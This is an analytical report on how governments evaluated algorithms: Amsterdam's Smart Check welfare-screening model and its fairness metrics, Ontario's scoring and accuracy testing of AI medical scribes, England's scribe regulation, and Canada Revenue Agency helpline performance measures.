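| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was biased against Dutch people on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes, and against non-Dutch people on the other three measures. An official could defend the model because two-thirds of its flags on non-Dutch people were correct. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her file could object that she had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

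Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because, in their view, it measures how efficient the flags are and captures little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate. Staff need to investigate only the people the model flags, then divide the number of wrong flags by the number of people flagged. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged people had nothing wrong, and Weerts warns that an agency can't estimate the rate reliably from past checks without further assumptions.

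Discrimination law may require a broader comparison. Weerts notes that being selected for a check through risk profiling is by definition a disadvantage, even if no penalty follows. On that view, the comparison should also include people the model flagged correctly, and the city would have to justify flagging 53% of one group and 35% of the other. It could try to show that its aim was legitimate and that the model was a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Weerts stresses that no metric can replace a court's judgment on those questions.

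### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The base rate, here the share of a group that is investigation-worthy, connects the false positive share to the false positive rate:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For Dutch people, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 0.53, so 53% were not investigation-worthy and 47% were (the base rate). For non-Dutch people, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 0.40, so the base rate was 60%.

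These rates are far too high for ordinary welfare applicants and look much more like those from the old investigations, so the matrices probably describe people the city had already singled out. This is somewhat uncertain, because Lighthouse Reports gives the same gap in wrong flags, about 30%, as the result of a test on more recent applications. Either way, the 60% is the share that city staff *recorded* as investigation-worthy, and if they were too suspicious of non-Dutch people, the true share is lower.

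If the city took these base rates as given and lowered the false positive rate for non-Dutch people to the Dutch rate of 25.86%, the model would wrongly flag 13.7% of all Dutch people but only 10.4% of all non-Dutch people. If it instead equalised these false positive shares at 13.7%, the wrong flags in the non-Dutch group would fall on the 40.3% who had nothing wrong. Their false positive rate would then be 13.7 ÷ 0.403, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch people.

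As long as the base rates differ, the two measures can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly, which no real screening tool achieves. Even if the model satisfied the city's chosen fairness formula exactly, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be about a third more likely to be investigated than an equally innocent Dutch applicant.

These fairness measures conflict only in part. A model could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of its flags in each. The share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share (14% of each group) would then be equal, and only the false positive rates would differ, at 26% and 35%.

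The gaps between groups can shrink on all four measures at once, although the arithmetic rules out perfect equality on all four. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point when it compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose better data let the city build a model that found 240 investigation-worthy Dutch people instead of 209 and wrongly flagged 130 instead of 137. Among non-Dutch people, it still found 354 but wrongly flagged 160 instead of 177.

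| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.2 |

The imagined model is fairer on every measure because it is more accurate. Trade-offs become hard to avoid once accuracy stops improving, because designers can then only move errors from one group to another. Amsterdam was largely in that position because it corrected its model by changing how much weight each old file had in training, which added no new information about anyone.

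### Reweighting the old files

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than those with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

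The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city had to choose between two biased processes that burdened different people, although overall the model's bias against vulnerable groups was worse. If the city had tested only the model, it could have concluded that automation would introduce bias into a neutral process.

The team knew the project would end if they couldn't correct this. Setting a higher threshold for non-Western applicants might have worked, but it would have made nationality an explicit factor in each decision, which Dutch law allows only in exceptional cases. The city instead reweighted the training data so that some past files influenced the model more than others.

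A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose the old files cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 50 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A model trained on these files can learn that features common among non-Western applicants go with errors. To break the link, the analyst makes both groups look as if they had 55:

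| Old files | Number | Weight of each file | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.13 | 45 |

The city's analysts set weights in the same directions. They needed people's nationalities to do this, but the finished model didn't use nationality to score anyone.

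In testing, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals, as the city wanted. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, told the reporters: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

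That was a generous reading, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The difference between men and women remained, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. The harm to parents wasn't mathematically inevitable, so a wider test might have led to a correction that avoided it.

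Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a more general version of this problem in a letter to officials. A model that treated migrants fairly on average might still discriminate against migrant women, and one that treated migrant women fairly might still discriminate against those in certain postcodes. Testing smaller groups doesn't fully solve this, because the results become less reliable as the groups shrink. Weerts gives the example of a selection rate based on ten women's CVs, which changes a lot if the tool picks one more or one fewer woman.

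### The pilot

Published accounts give different dates for the pilot. The Pulitzer Center version reports that officials planned to start in March 2023. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a national public list of government algorithms, gives April to July. These also seem to be planned dates, since the entry describes what the city will decide once the pilot is over. The launch was probably delayed, and the June to August dates given by Lighthouse Reports are the most likely. They come from reporters who analysed the pilot's results, and they fit the September 2023 end date that the register gives for the system.

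The two accounts also disagree about what the caseworkers did. According to the Pulitzer Center version, a human would review each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. The register supports Lighthouse Reports. It describes the model labelling every application before an enforcement officer checked the flagged ones. The rest went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer an application for investigation if something seemed wrong. Nothing in the register suggests that caseworkers made a separate selection.

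One of the four goals was to do better than caseworkers, but without a parallel selection, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance on other applications.

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model did badly on all four goals.

| Goal | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Investigate fewer applicants | More flagged |
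| Make a higher share of investigations justified | Barely any change |
| Avoid bias | Women 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag; Dutch nationals more likely than others |
| Outperform caseworkers | No better at finding applications that deserved a closer look |

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, so the city may have taken another year to abandon the model itself. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

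Amsterdam had a measure of fairness, and its team expected the project to be cancelled if the model failed, but neither main account mentions a pass mark, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points between groups. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, but no pilot of 1,600 applications could have proved the absence of discrimination. Shortly before the decision to stop, the city's audit office had urged the executive to discuss with the council how certain it should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In its formal reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive agreed and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The reply is about algorithms in general and doesn't name Smart Check, but it shows that the city still hadn't settled the question after the pilot.

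### What went wrong between the test and the pilot

The increase in flags is the easier result to explain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants because the training files contained a much higher share of investigation-worthy cases. Rough arithmetic supports this. If 7% of applicants are investigation-worthy and the model keeps the error rates it had for Dutch people in the first matrices, then of 1,000 applicants it would rightly flag 31 of the 70 who deserve investigation and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Only 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% in the matrices, and it would send investigators almost four times as many people as the caseworkers did.

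As Lighthouse Reports points out, a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. A larger share of those flags would probably have been correct, but the model would also have missed more of the 70, and it was already missing over half of them in this example. Raising the threshold might therefore have achieved the goal of fewer investigations without making the model better at telling good applications from bad.

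The reversal in bias is harder to explain, because a change in base rates alone would have pushed the results the other way. If reweighting had equalised the false positive shares at the base rates in the matrices, the false positive rates would still have been about 26% for Dutch people and 34% for non-Dutch people. At those rates, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 32% of non-Dutch applicants in a population where only 7% of each group is investigation-worthy. The pilot found more wrong flags among Dutch applicants, so something else must have changed.

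The city may have overcorrected. Reweighting made the model more likely to flag people who resembled Western applicants in the old files. If the applicants of summer 2023 differed from those in the test, perhaps in their assets or housing, weights that balanced the groups in the test could have unbalanced them among the new applicants. This explanation fits the result for nationality, but it fits the result for gender less well, because the bias moved from men to women even though the city hadn't reweighted by gender.

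Chance could explain some of the reversal. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the pilot had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also a 22% difference, that probability would be less than 4%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the counts. Comparing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. The city sent Lighthouse Reports results for eight ways of dividing the applicants. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a gap by luck and they were all independent (they were not quite), the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%.

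The near-equal test result that persuaded the city to go ahead could also have been partly luck. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it couldn't fully reproduce its own figures. The new results for the reweighted model were similar to those in the city's bias report, but the differences were too large to be explained by rounding.

The pilot and the caseworkers were biased in the same direction, which may also be relevant. In both cases, staff decided which flags were wrong, using a label the city knew was subjective. If staff cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily after a flag, those groups would show more "wrong" flags no matter who flagged them. No published evidence confirms this, but the city could have checked by having two officers judge the same files independently, without knowing who had flagged them.

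De Koning and others on the team didn't think the results necessarily justified scrapping the model, and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. More time on the same design would have produced more data but still no comparison with caseworkers. A better design would have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then investigated a random sample of the unflagged applications from both halves. That sample would be the hardest part to arrange. If 3% of unflagged applications contained a serious error, investigating 200 would find about six, and the other 194 people would be investigated even though their applications had no serious error. Data specialists in the Dutch public sector told Weerts that inspectors tend to see such checks as a waste of their time.

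### An objection that a better score would not answer

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who speak for people on welfare, had opposed Smart Check well before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and responded to its comments by using fewer variables and leaving out age. But after two more meetings, the council no longer wanted to take part in the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the use of an algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

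The letter doesn't discuss fairness formulas, and none could have answered its objection. Even if the model had spread needless investigations evenly, the city would still have been profiling every applicant to find the 3%. De Zwart took a similar view and called the system's problems "unfixable". He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city went ahead despite such objections, which the Dutch rights assessment has a place for in its steps on necessity and proportionality. The Algorithm Register lists that assessment among those the city completed for Smart Check.

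The city's later description of the episode is rather selective. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, presents the project as an example of citizen participation to which the council gave "valuable input", but its summary leaves out the request to stop. Elected councillors had even less influence. They heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin it, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

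The Participation Council's 3% figure might understate how many applications justified a closer look, because the city wanted to catch honest mistakes before they turned into debts, as well as fraud. Applicants also faced suspicion without the model, since a caseworker already screened every application, and rejecting Smart Check left that screening in place. This doesn't defeat the objection, because people can reasonably mind a statistical profile more than a caseworker's reading of their file.

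When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to the process it had tested and found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uncomfortable with this. He argued that many of de Zwart's criticisms also applied to caseworkers, and that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, wasn't surprised that the existing process discriminated, because the council had always said so.

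Chen's question would be more troubling if Smart Check had worked. Because the model flagged more people and was no better at finding errors than the city's caseworkers, the city had no reason to replace them, whatever the fairness results. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but that finding had no comparable consequence. In its letter to the audit office, the executive agreed that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in algorithms. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The city can calculate the false positive share for caseworkers from the same records as before, so it could set a limit on the gap between groups and publish the figure each year, whether caseworkers or a model does the flagging.

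## Ontario's scoring of AI medical note-takers

Amsterdam measured fairness carefully but never seems to have set a pass mark. The Canadian province of Ontario set one of 371 points out of 530 when it chose suppliers of AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. But the pass mark applied only to the total score, and the accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points.

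Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the competition with advice from the Ministry of Health and two health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The winners joined a "vendor of record" list, which took effect in April 2025 with 20 vendors. Clinicians can buy from the list at a discount, but they can also buy a note-taker from any other vendor. Most of what is known about the scoring comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit by the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence.

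### Two stages and seven criteria

According to *Tender-20123*, Supply Ontario's web page about the list, the scribes are meant to reduce paperwork so that clinicians can focus on patients. None of the 530 points were awarded for the time a scribe saved or the attention patients received.

In the first stage, vendors declared that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Every vendor that made these declarations moved to the second stage, where evaluators scored it on 51 requirements in seven groups.

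| Criterion | Requirements | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 7 | 159 | 30.0% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 10 | 130 | 24.5% | 89 |
| System security | 15 | 93 | 17.5% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 1 | 53 | 10.0% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 11 | 47 | 8.9% | 43 |
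| Business, such as training and price | 6 | 28 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 1 | 20 | 3.8% | 12 |
| **Total** | **51** | **530** | **100%** | **405** |

The auditor's main breakdown puts security at only 11% because it lists two parts of that criterion separately: 10 points for assessments of security threats and privacy risks, and 20 points for an outside auditor's report on the vendor's controls. The privacy criterion includes 10 points, or 2% of the total, for controls against bias.

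The seven questions about a vendor's presence in Ontario covered topics such as ownership, local partnerships and the location of its headquarters. Each was worth almost 23 points on average, more than the whole accuracy test. A vendor could earn another 53 points by accepting the province's contract without changes.

Both criteria are defensible. A local company may be easier to hold to account, and an elected government may want to support local industry. But supporting local industry is a different goal from reducing paperwork, and Supply Ontario doesn't tell clinicians how much that goal counted. The overview of key criteria on the agency's page lists clinical features, privacy and security but omits presence in Ontario, which carried the most points.

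### What a bidder could fail and still be approved

Supply Ontario set no minimum score for any single criterion in the second stage. The table shows how five possible bidders would have fared under that rule, and how they would have fared if the agency had also required at least 10 or 14 of the 20 points for accuracy. Fourteen points is 70%, the same share the agency required of the total.

| Bidder | Total | Actual rule | Minimum of 10 for accuracy | Minimum of 14 for accuracy |
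|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on accuracy, security and bias controls; full marks elsewhere | 407 | Approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| Average approved vendor | 405 | Approved | Approved | Rejected |
| Average approved vendor, but zero on accuracy | 393 | Approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| No presence in Ontario; full marks elsewhere | 371 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| No presence in Ontario; 90% elsewhere | 334 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

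The first bidder is an extreme case, because it could lose no more than 36 points on everything else and pass. The third is more worrying, because an otherwise ordinary vendor could have submitted worthless notes and still passed by 22 points. The auditor published only average scores, so it isn't clear how many of the 20 vendors would have missed either minimum.

Spence recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future AI procurements, and set minimum scores for them. The agency rejected the new weights but accepted the minimums. Minimum scores do more than higher weights to stop a very bad product. Even if accuracy had been worth 159 points and presence in Ontario 20, the reverse of their actual weights, a bidder with zero for accuracy and full marks elsewhere would still have scored 371 and passed.

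Weights matter more for ordinary bidders. With the same swap, the average approved vendor would have scored about 370 and narrowly failed. In its reply, the agency also says the new minimums are meant to emphasise security and privacy, but it doesn't mention accuracy or bias. If the agency sets no minimum for accuracy, the third bidder in the table could pass again.

A vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to reach the required 371 points, because that presence was worth 159 of the 530 available. This may have affected Heidi Health, an Australian company that was still choosing the location of its first Canadian office. Supply Ontario left Heidi's scribe off the first list. In an open letter asking clinicians to protest, the company's chief executive, Thomas Kelly, wrote that they used Heidi in 1.5 million Canadian consultations a month.

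The letter gives no score, so Heidi may have lost its points elsewhere. But if it had earned 40 points for presence, it would have needed 89% of the remaining points, while the average approved vendor got 73% of them. British Columbia's health services agency included Heidi among its six recommended vendors, according to Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026). Heidi has since joined Ontario's list too.

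### Taking vendors at their word

Supply Ontario defended its weights by arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave enough emphasis to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. That argument fails because no one checked whether vendors met the mandatory requirements. The first stage consisted of vendors' declarations about themselves.

The second stage also relied heavily on declarations. Vendors could submit security documents or just a timeline for providing them. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. When a vendor did submit an audit report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks particular to AI. They accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe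 how they handled bias but did not have to provide test results.

Officials then presented these declarations to doctors as established facts. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), the notice that launched the list, told clinicians that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, security and privacy. OntarioMD gave doctors a similar assurance. Supply Ontario's page states that vendors were required to provide at least one recognised security certification, though most approved vendors had submitted none during the competition.

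Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, think this reliance on vendors matters more than the invented content that made headlines. They argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that independent verification is the auditor's most important recommendation. This is persuasive because a doctor can notice a wrong drug in a note but has no practical way to find out where a company stores its recordings.

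The case of ADGScribe, an approved vendor, suggests that vendors' declarations may be unreliable. Its website carried praise from two doctors, but Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* that neither is registered to practise anywhere in Canada. They also found the doctors' photographs on other websites under different names. The company didn't respond to their questions. Testimonials carried no points, and a false one wouldn't prove that the company's security declarations were also false, but an agency that relies on vendors' honesty should at least look for easily checked signs of dishonesty.

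Supply Ontario has since required all current scribe vendors to provide an outside audit report every year. For future AI purchases, it will ask vendors for the results of bias tests. Results are better than a description of a process, but vendors will still choose whom to test unless the agency specifies the sample.

### What two recordings can establish

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes on their own premises, then sent back the notes and a signed statement that they hadn't edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then compared the notes with the recordings.

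The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Nine systems invented content that was not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

Evaluators seem to have treated even serious errors as partial failures. If the 12 vendors that recorded the wrong drug had all scored zero, the average across all 20 vendors could have been at most 8 out of 20. It was 12, so those 12 vendors must have averaged at least 5 points. A separate rule failing any vendor that recorded the wrong drug would have been clearer than a minimum score, though it might have left the province with only eight vendors.

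Two recordings can show that a product makes a particular mistake, but they provide very little evidence of how often. A scribe that invents something in one visit out of ten has an 81% chance of inventing nothing in two recordings. The 11 systems that invented nothing may therefore be no safer than some of the nine that did. To be 95% confident that a scribe makes a certain error in fewer than 5% of visits, evaluators would need about 60 notes in a row without that error. At 10 minutes a note, checking 60 notes from each of 20 vendors would take 200 hours, which seems reasonable for software that thousands of doctors will use.

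Because every vendor received the same recordings, their errors may also have a common cause. If the prescribed drug had a name that was easy to mishear, all 12 wrong drugs could result from one unclear moment. On these recordings, 60% of vendors got a drug wrong, but the share of ordinary visits in which a scribe does so could be much lower. Two recordings also could not cover Ontario's range of accents, which Spence gives as an example of how bias could enter the notes.

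The test also had no baseline, at least in the auditor's account. Doctors forget details and write down the wrong thing too, particularly when they finish their notes late in the evening. Evaluators could have compared the AI scribes with current practice by having a few doctors write their own notes for the same two consultations.

Letting vendors work unobserved probably made the results look better than they should have. If a scribe produced a flawed note 40% of the time, a vendor that ran the recording five times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one clean note to submit. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, but the chance to do so makes the errors in the submitted notes harder to excuse. Spence recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider them.

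Canada Health Infoway, which ran a national programme offering scribes to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, has already used live demonstrations. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which Infoway and Spence both presented, reports that Infoway's outside advisory group set the requirements and took part in testing vendors. A live demonstration makes it harder to pick the best of several attempts, but it covers only one consultation.

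### A face check tested on 214 people

Ontario had a written rule on representative testing when Spence examined its Document Verification Service, which will verify people's identity before they use government services online. Users will take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their head, and the software will check whether they are a real person and whether their face matches their identity document. The province expects to use the service for social assistance and health programmes in future, so a false rejection could delay someone's access to benefits.

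The province's AI directive requires ministries to choose systems trained and tested on representative data. The ministry responsible for the service relied on two reports from the vendor. In the first, from November 2022, the vendor tested 214 people and described the group as "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from February 2023, covered the part of the system that detects fake faces. It included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, so it provided no evidence about users in their forties or eighties.

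Both reports predate the province's September 2023 AI framework. The ministry didn't challenge the reports' limitations, and during the audit it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

Suppose 5% of the 214 people, or about 11, belonged to a particular ethnic group, and the software wrongly rejected 10% of that group. There would be a 31% chance that it rejected none of the 11, and the report would then show a perfect result for them. With 200 people from the group, the chance of seeing no rejections would be practically zero. A sample can match the population and still contain too few people from a small group, so the directive's word "representative" isn't enough for an acceptance criterion. The ministry needed to specify a minimum number of people from each group and a maximum rate of false rejections.

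The ministry accepted the recommendation to validate vendors' tests. It says it has since adopted a phased launch with more diverse test users and kept other ways to get services, including in person. Spence's office hasn't verified this. An in-person alternative would reduce the harm of a false rejection, though less for people who live far from an office or can't easily travel.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

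Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings on scribes. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* reports him as saying that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors occurred only during testing. He added that doctors using scribes saved an average of five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that scribes were already in use and that her own doctor had used one during her visit.

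The argument about testing is weak. Tests are meant to find errors before patients are exposed to them, but Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors after finding errors in their products. The products may have improved since, but the agency would have to test them again to know.

The argument about doctors' review is better, because a doctor who was in the room is well placed to notice the wrong drug or an examination that never happened. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to check the notes, but the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario agreed only to look into whether mandatory confirmation was feasible. Even if it were required, a doctor could click to confirm without checking the notes.

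Review probably works less well for omissions, because a reader can't question a sentence that isn't there, and missing mental-health details were the most common problem in the test. Review also takes up some of the time that scribes are supposed to save. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week and saves six hours is saving less than four minutes a patient, and could save more by reading each note less carefully.

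About 5,000 Ontario physicians use an AI scribe, and a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that there were no known reports of patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because an error in a note could lead to the wrong treatment months later without anyone connecting the two.

The number of errors that get past doctors depends on how often scribes make them and how often doctors catch them. Suppose each of the 5,000 physicians sees 100 patients a week, 2% of the notes contain a serious error, and doctors catch 95% of those errors. Doctors would then approve 500 notes with serious errors each week. Neither percentage is known for Ontario. The province could estimate how often doctors catch errors by having them conduct simulated consultations, planting errors in the resulting notes, and counting how many the doctors correct.

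In an independent evaluation of Infoway's programme, about 90% of clinicians rated their AI scribe as valuable and about 80% felt more engaged with patients, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Roughly three-quarters reported saving time. These results concern the programme's goals, which Ontario's 530 points did not measure. But they are self-reported, so they don't account for errors the clinicians overlooked.

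Patients can in principle refuse an AI scribe, since the province requires their consent. *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urges them to refuse because of the risks. But they may not be free to do so. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient who had asked not to have a scribe used.

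### England's rules before and after July 2026

Spence compared Ontario unfavourably with England. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service there, told hospitals and doctors to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also asks each organisation to prepare a safety case, audit the notes for accuracy and confirm that the product works for people with different accents. It asks organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

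These duties are more demanding than Ontario's, particularly after purchase, but England also relies on vendors' declarations. Suppliers certify themselves for its national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that they have completed the requirements. British rules require an outside body to certify a medical device only if it is in Class IIa or above, so registration in Class I didn't mean that anyone independent had tested the notes. Organisations should define their own measures of accuracy under the guidance, which sets no national pass mark.

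The registration requirement that Spence praised has since become less certain. On 29 July 2026, two months after her report, the regulator MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England's earlier guidance had suggested that a scribe using generative AI to summarise likely would be one. A scribe still counts as a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if its maker advertises that it guides treatment, even if the software is otherwise identical to that of a scribe that doesn't count.

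The Royal College of Physicians worries that, under the new position, similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports concerns that the position relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The regulator's guidance gives some support to this second concern, since it calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. Asking a doctor to check every note isn't quite the same as a warning label, but both leave the flaw in the product and rely on the user to deal with it.

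England still requires scribes to meet clinical safety standards whether or not they are medical devices, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The firm says registration is required "where applicable" but expects that suppliers will generally need it to join the registry, so the practical effect of the change is not yet clear. Suppliers must also still provide evidence of benefit in the kind of NHS setting where they propose to sell, which makes the programme's goal part of the assessment. A case study can be enough, according to the notice for NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*.

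NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the regulator on the day of the change, says organisations should consider the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. NHS England also expects their contracts to include rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when a supplier updates its AI model. Ontario could usefully adopt these contract terms, because a vendor that replaces its model after approval is selling a product that the evaluators never tested.

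### Ontario's next purchases

Supply Ontario reopened its list in January 2026, but only to new vendors (Supply Ontario, 2026). The first 20 could not apply again, so the agency did not rescore them in that round. Bids closed on 23 January (tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, 2026), almost four months before Spence published her report, along with Supply Ontario's promise of minimum scores. The list now has 29 vendors.

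In July 2026, the province opened the competition for a much larger purchase, a primary care medical record system, according to Santis Health (2026). Supply Ontario is involved again, and the result will be another vendor-of-record list. Raza and Spithoff had urged the province to apply the lessons from the scribes before this procurement started. But Supply Ontario promised minimum scores only for AI-related systems, and a medical record system may not count as one.

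Spence's office will check after two years, and again after five, whether the agencies have followed her recommendations. The first check is due around May 2028. The scribe list expires on 27 April 2028, unless Supply Ontario uses its option to extend it for a year.

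## Speed and accuracy at Canada's tax helpline

Ontario gave the accuracy of AI-written medical notes 20 of its 530 points. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes and pays many benefits, also gave accuracy little weight when it appraised its phone agents. Complete and accurate answers counted for 9% of an agent's score, while keeping to the schedule counted for 22.5%.

Taxpayers can also ask the agency's chatbot, Charlie. Federal auditors tested both the agents and the chatbot in 2025, and most of the evidence comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises callers complete, accurate, clear and timely information, which is a reasonable definition of good service for a helpline. But the service standard for the phone lines covers only timeliness.

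### Which calls the 15-minute standard counts

The Canada Revenue Agency aims to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes when callers choose to speak to an agent. It met this standard in only one of the first six years.

| Fiscal year | Agents | Calls answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3,517 | 43% |
| 2020–21 | 5,323 | 33% |
| 2021–22 | 7,186 | 54% |
| 2022–23 | 7,782 | 70% |
| 2023–24 | 5,837 | 49% |
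| 2024–25 | 4,547 | 18% |

In June 2025 the figure was 5%. Staff cuts probably explain much of the decline, since the agency lost 22% of its agents in 2024–25 while calls rose 30%. The average wait doubled to 31 minutes.

The 18% is probably a share of the calls that agents answered, which would leave out two-thirds of the calls in 2024–25. The auditors don't say what it is a share of, but it can hardly be all calls. In 2023–24, 49% of all calls would have been 12.2 million, and agents answered only 12.5 million. Nearly every caller who got through would then have waited less than 15 minutes, yet the average wait was slightly longer than that.

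| What happened to the call, 2024–25 | Millions of calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answered | 10.4 | 32% |
| The call went to automated services | 14.2 | 44% |
| The caller hung up first | 7.6 | 24% |
| **Total** | **32.2** | **100%** |

On that reading, agents answered about 1.9 million calls within 15 minutes, or 6% of all calls. This measure is too harsh, because some callers only wanted the automated service and others called several times. But the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the caller an agent, a practice known as deflection.

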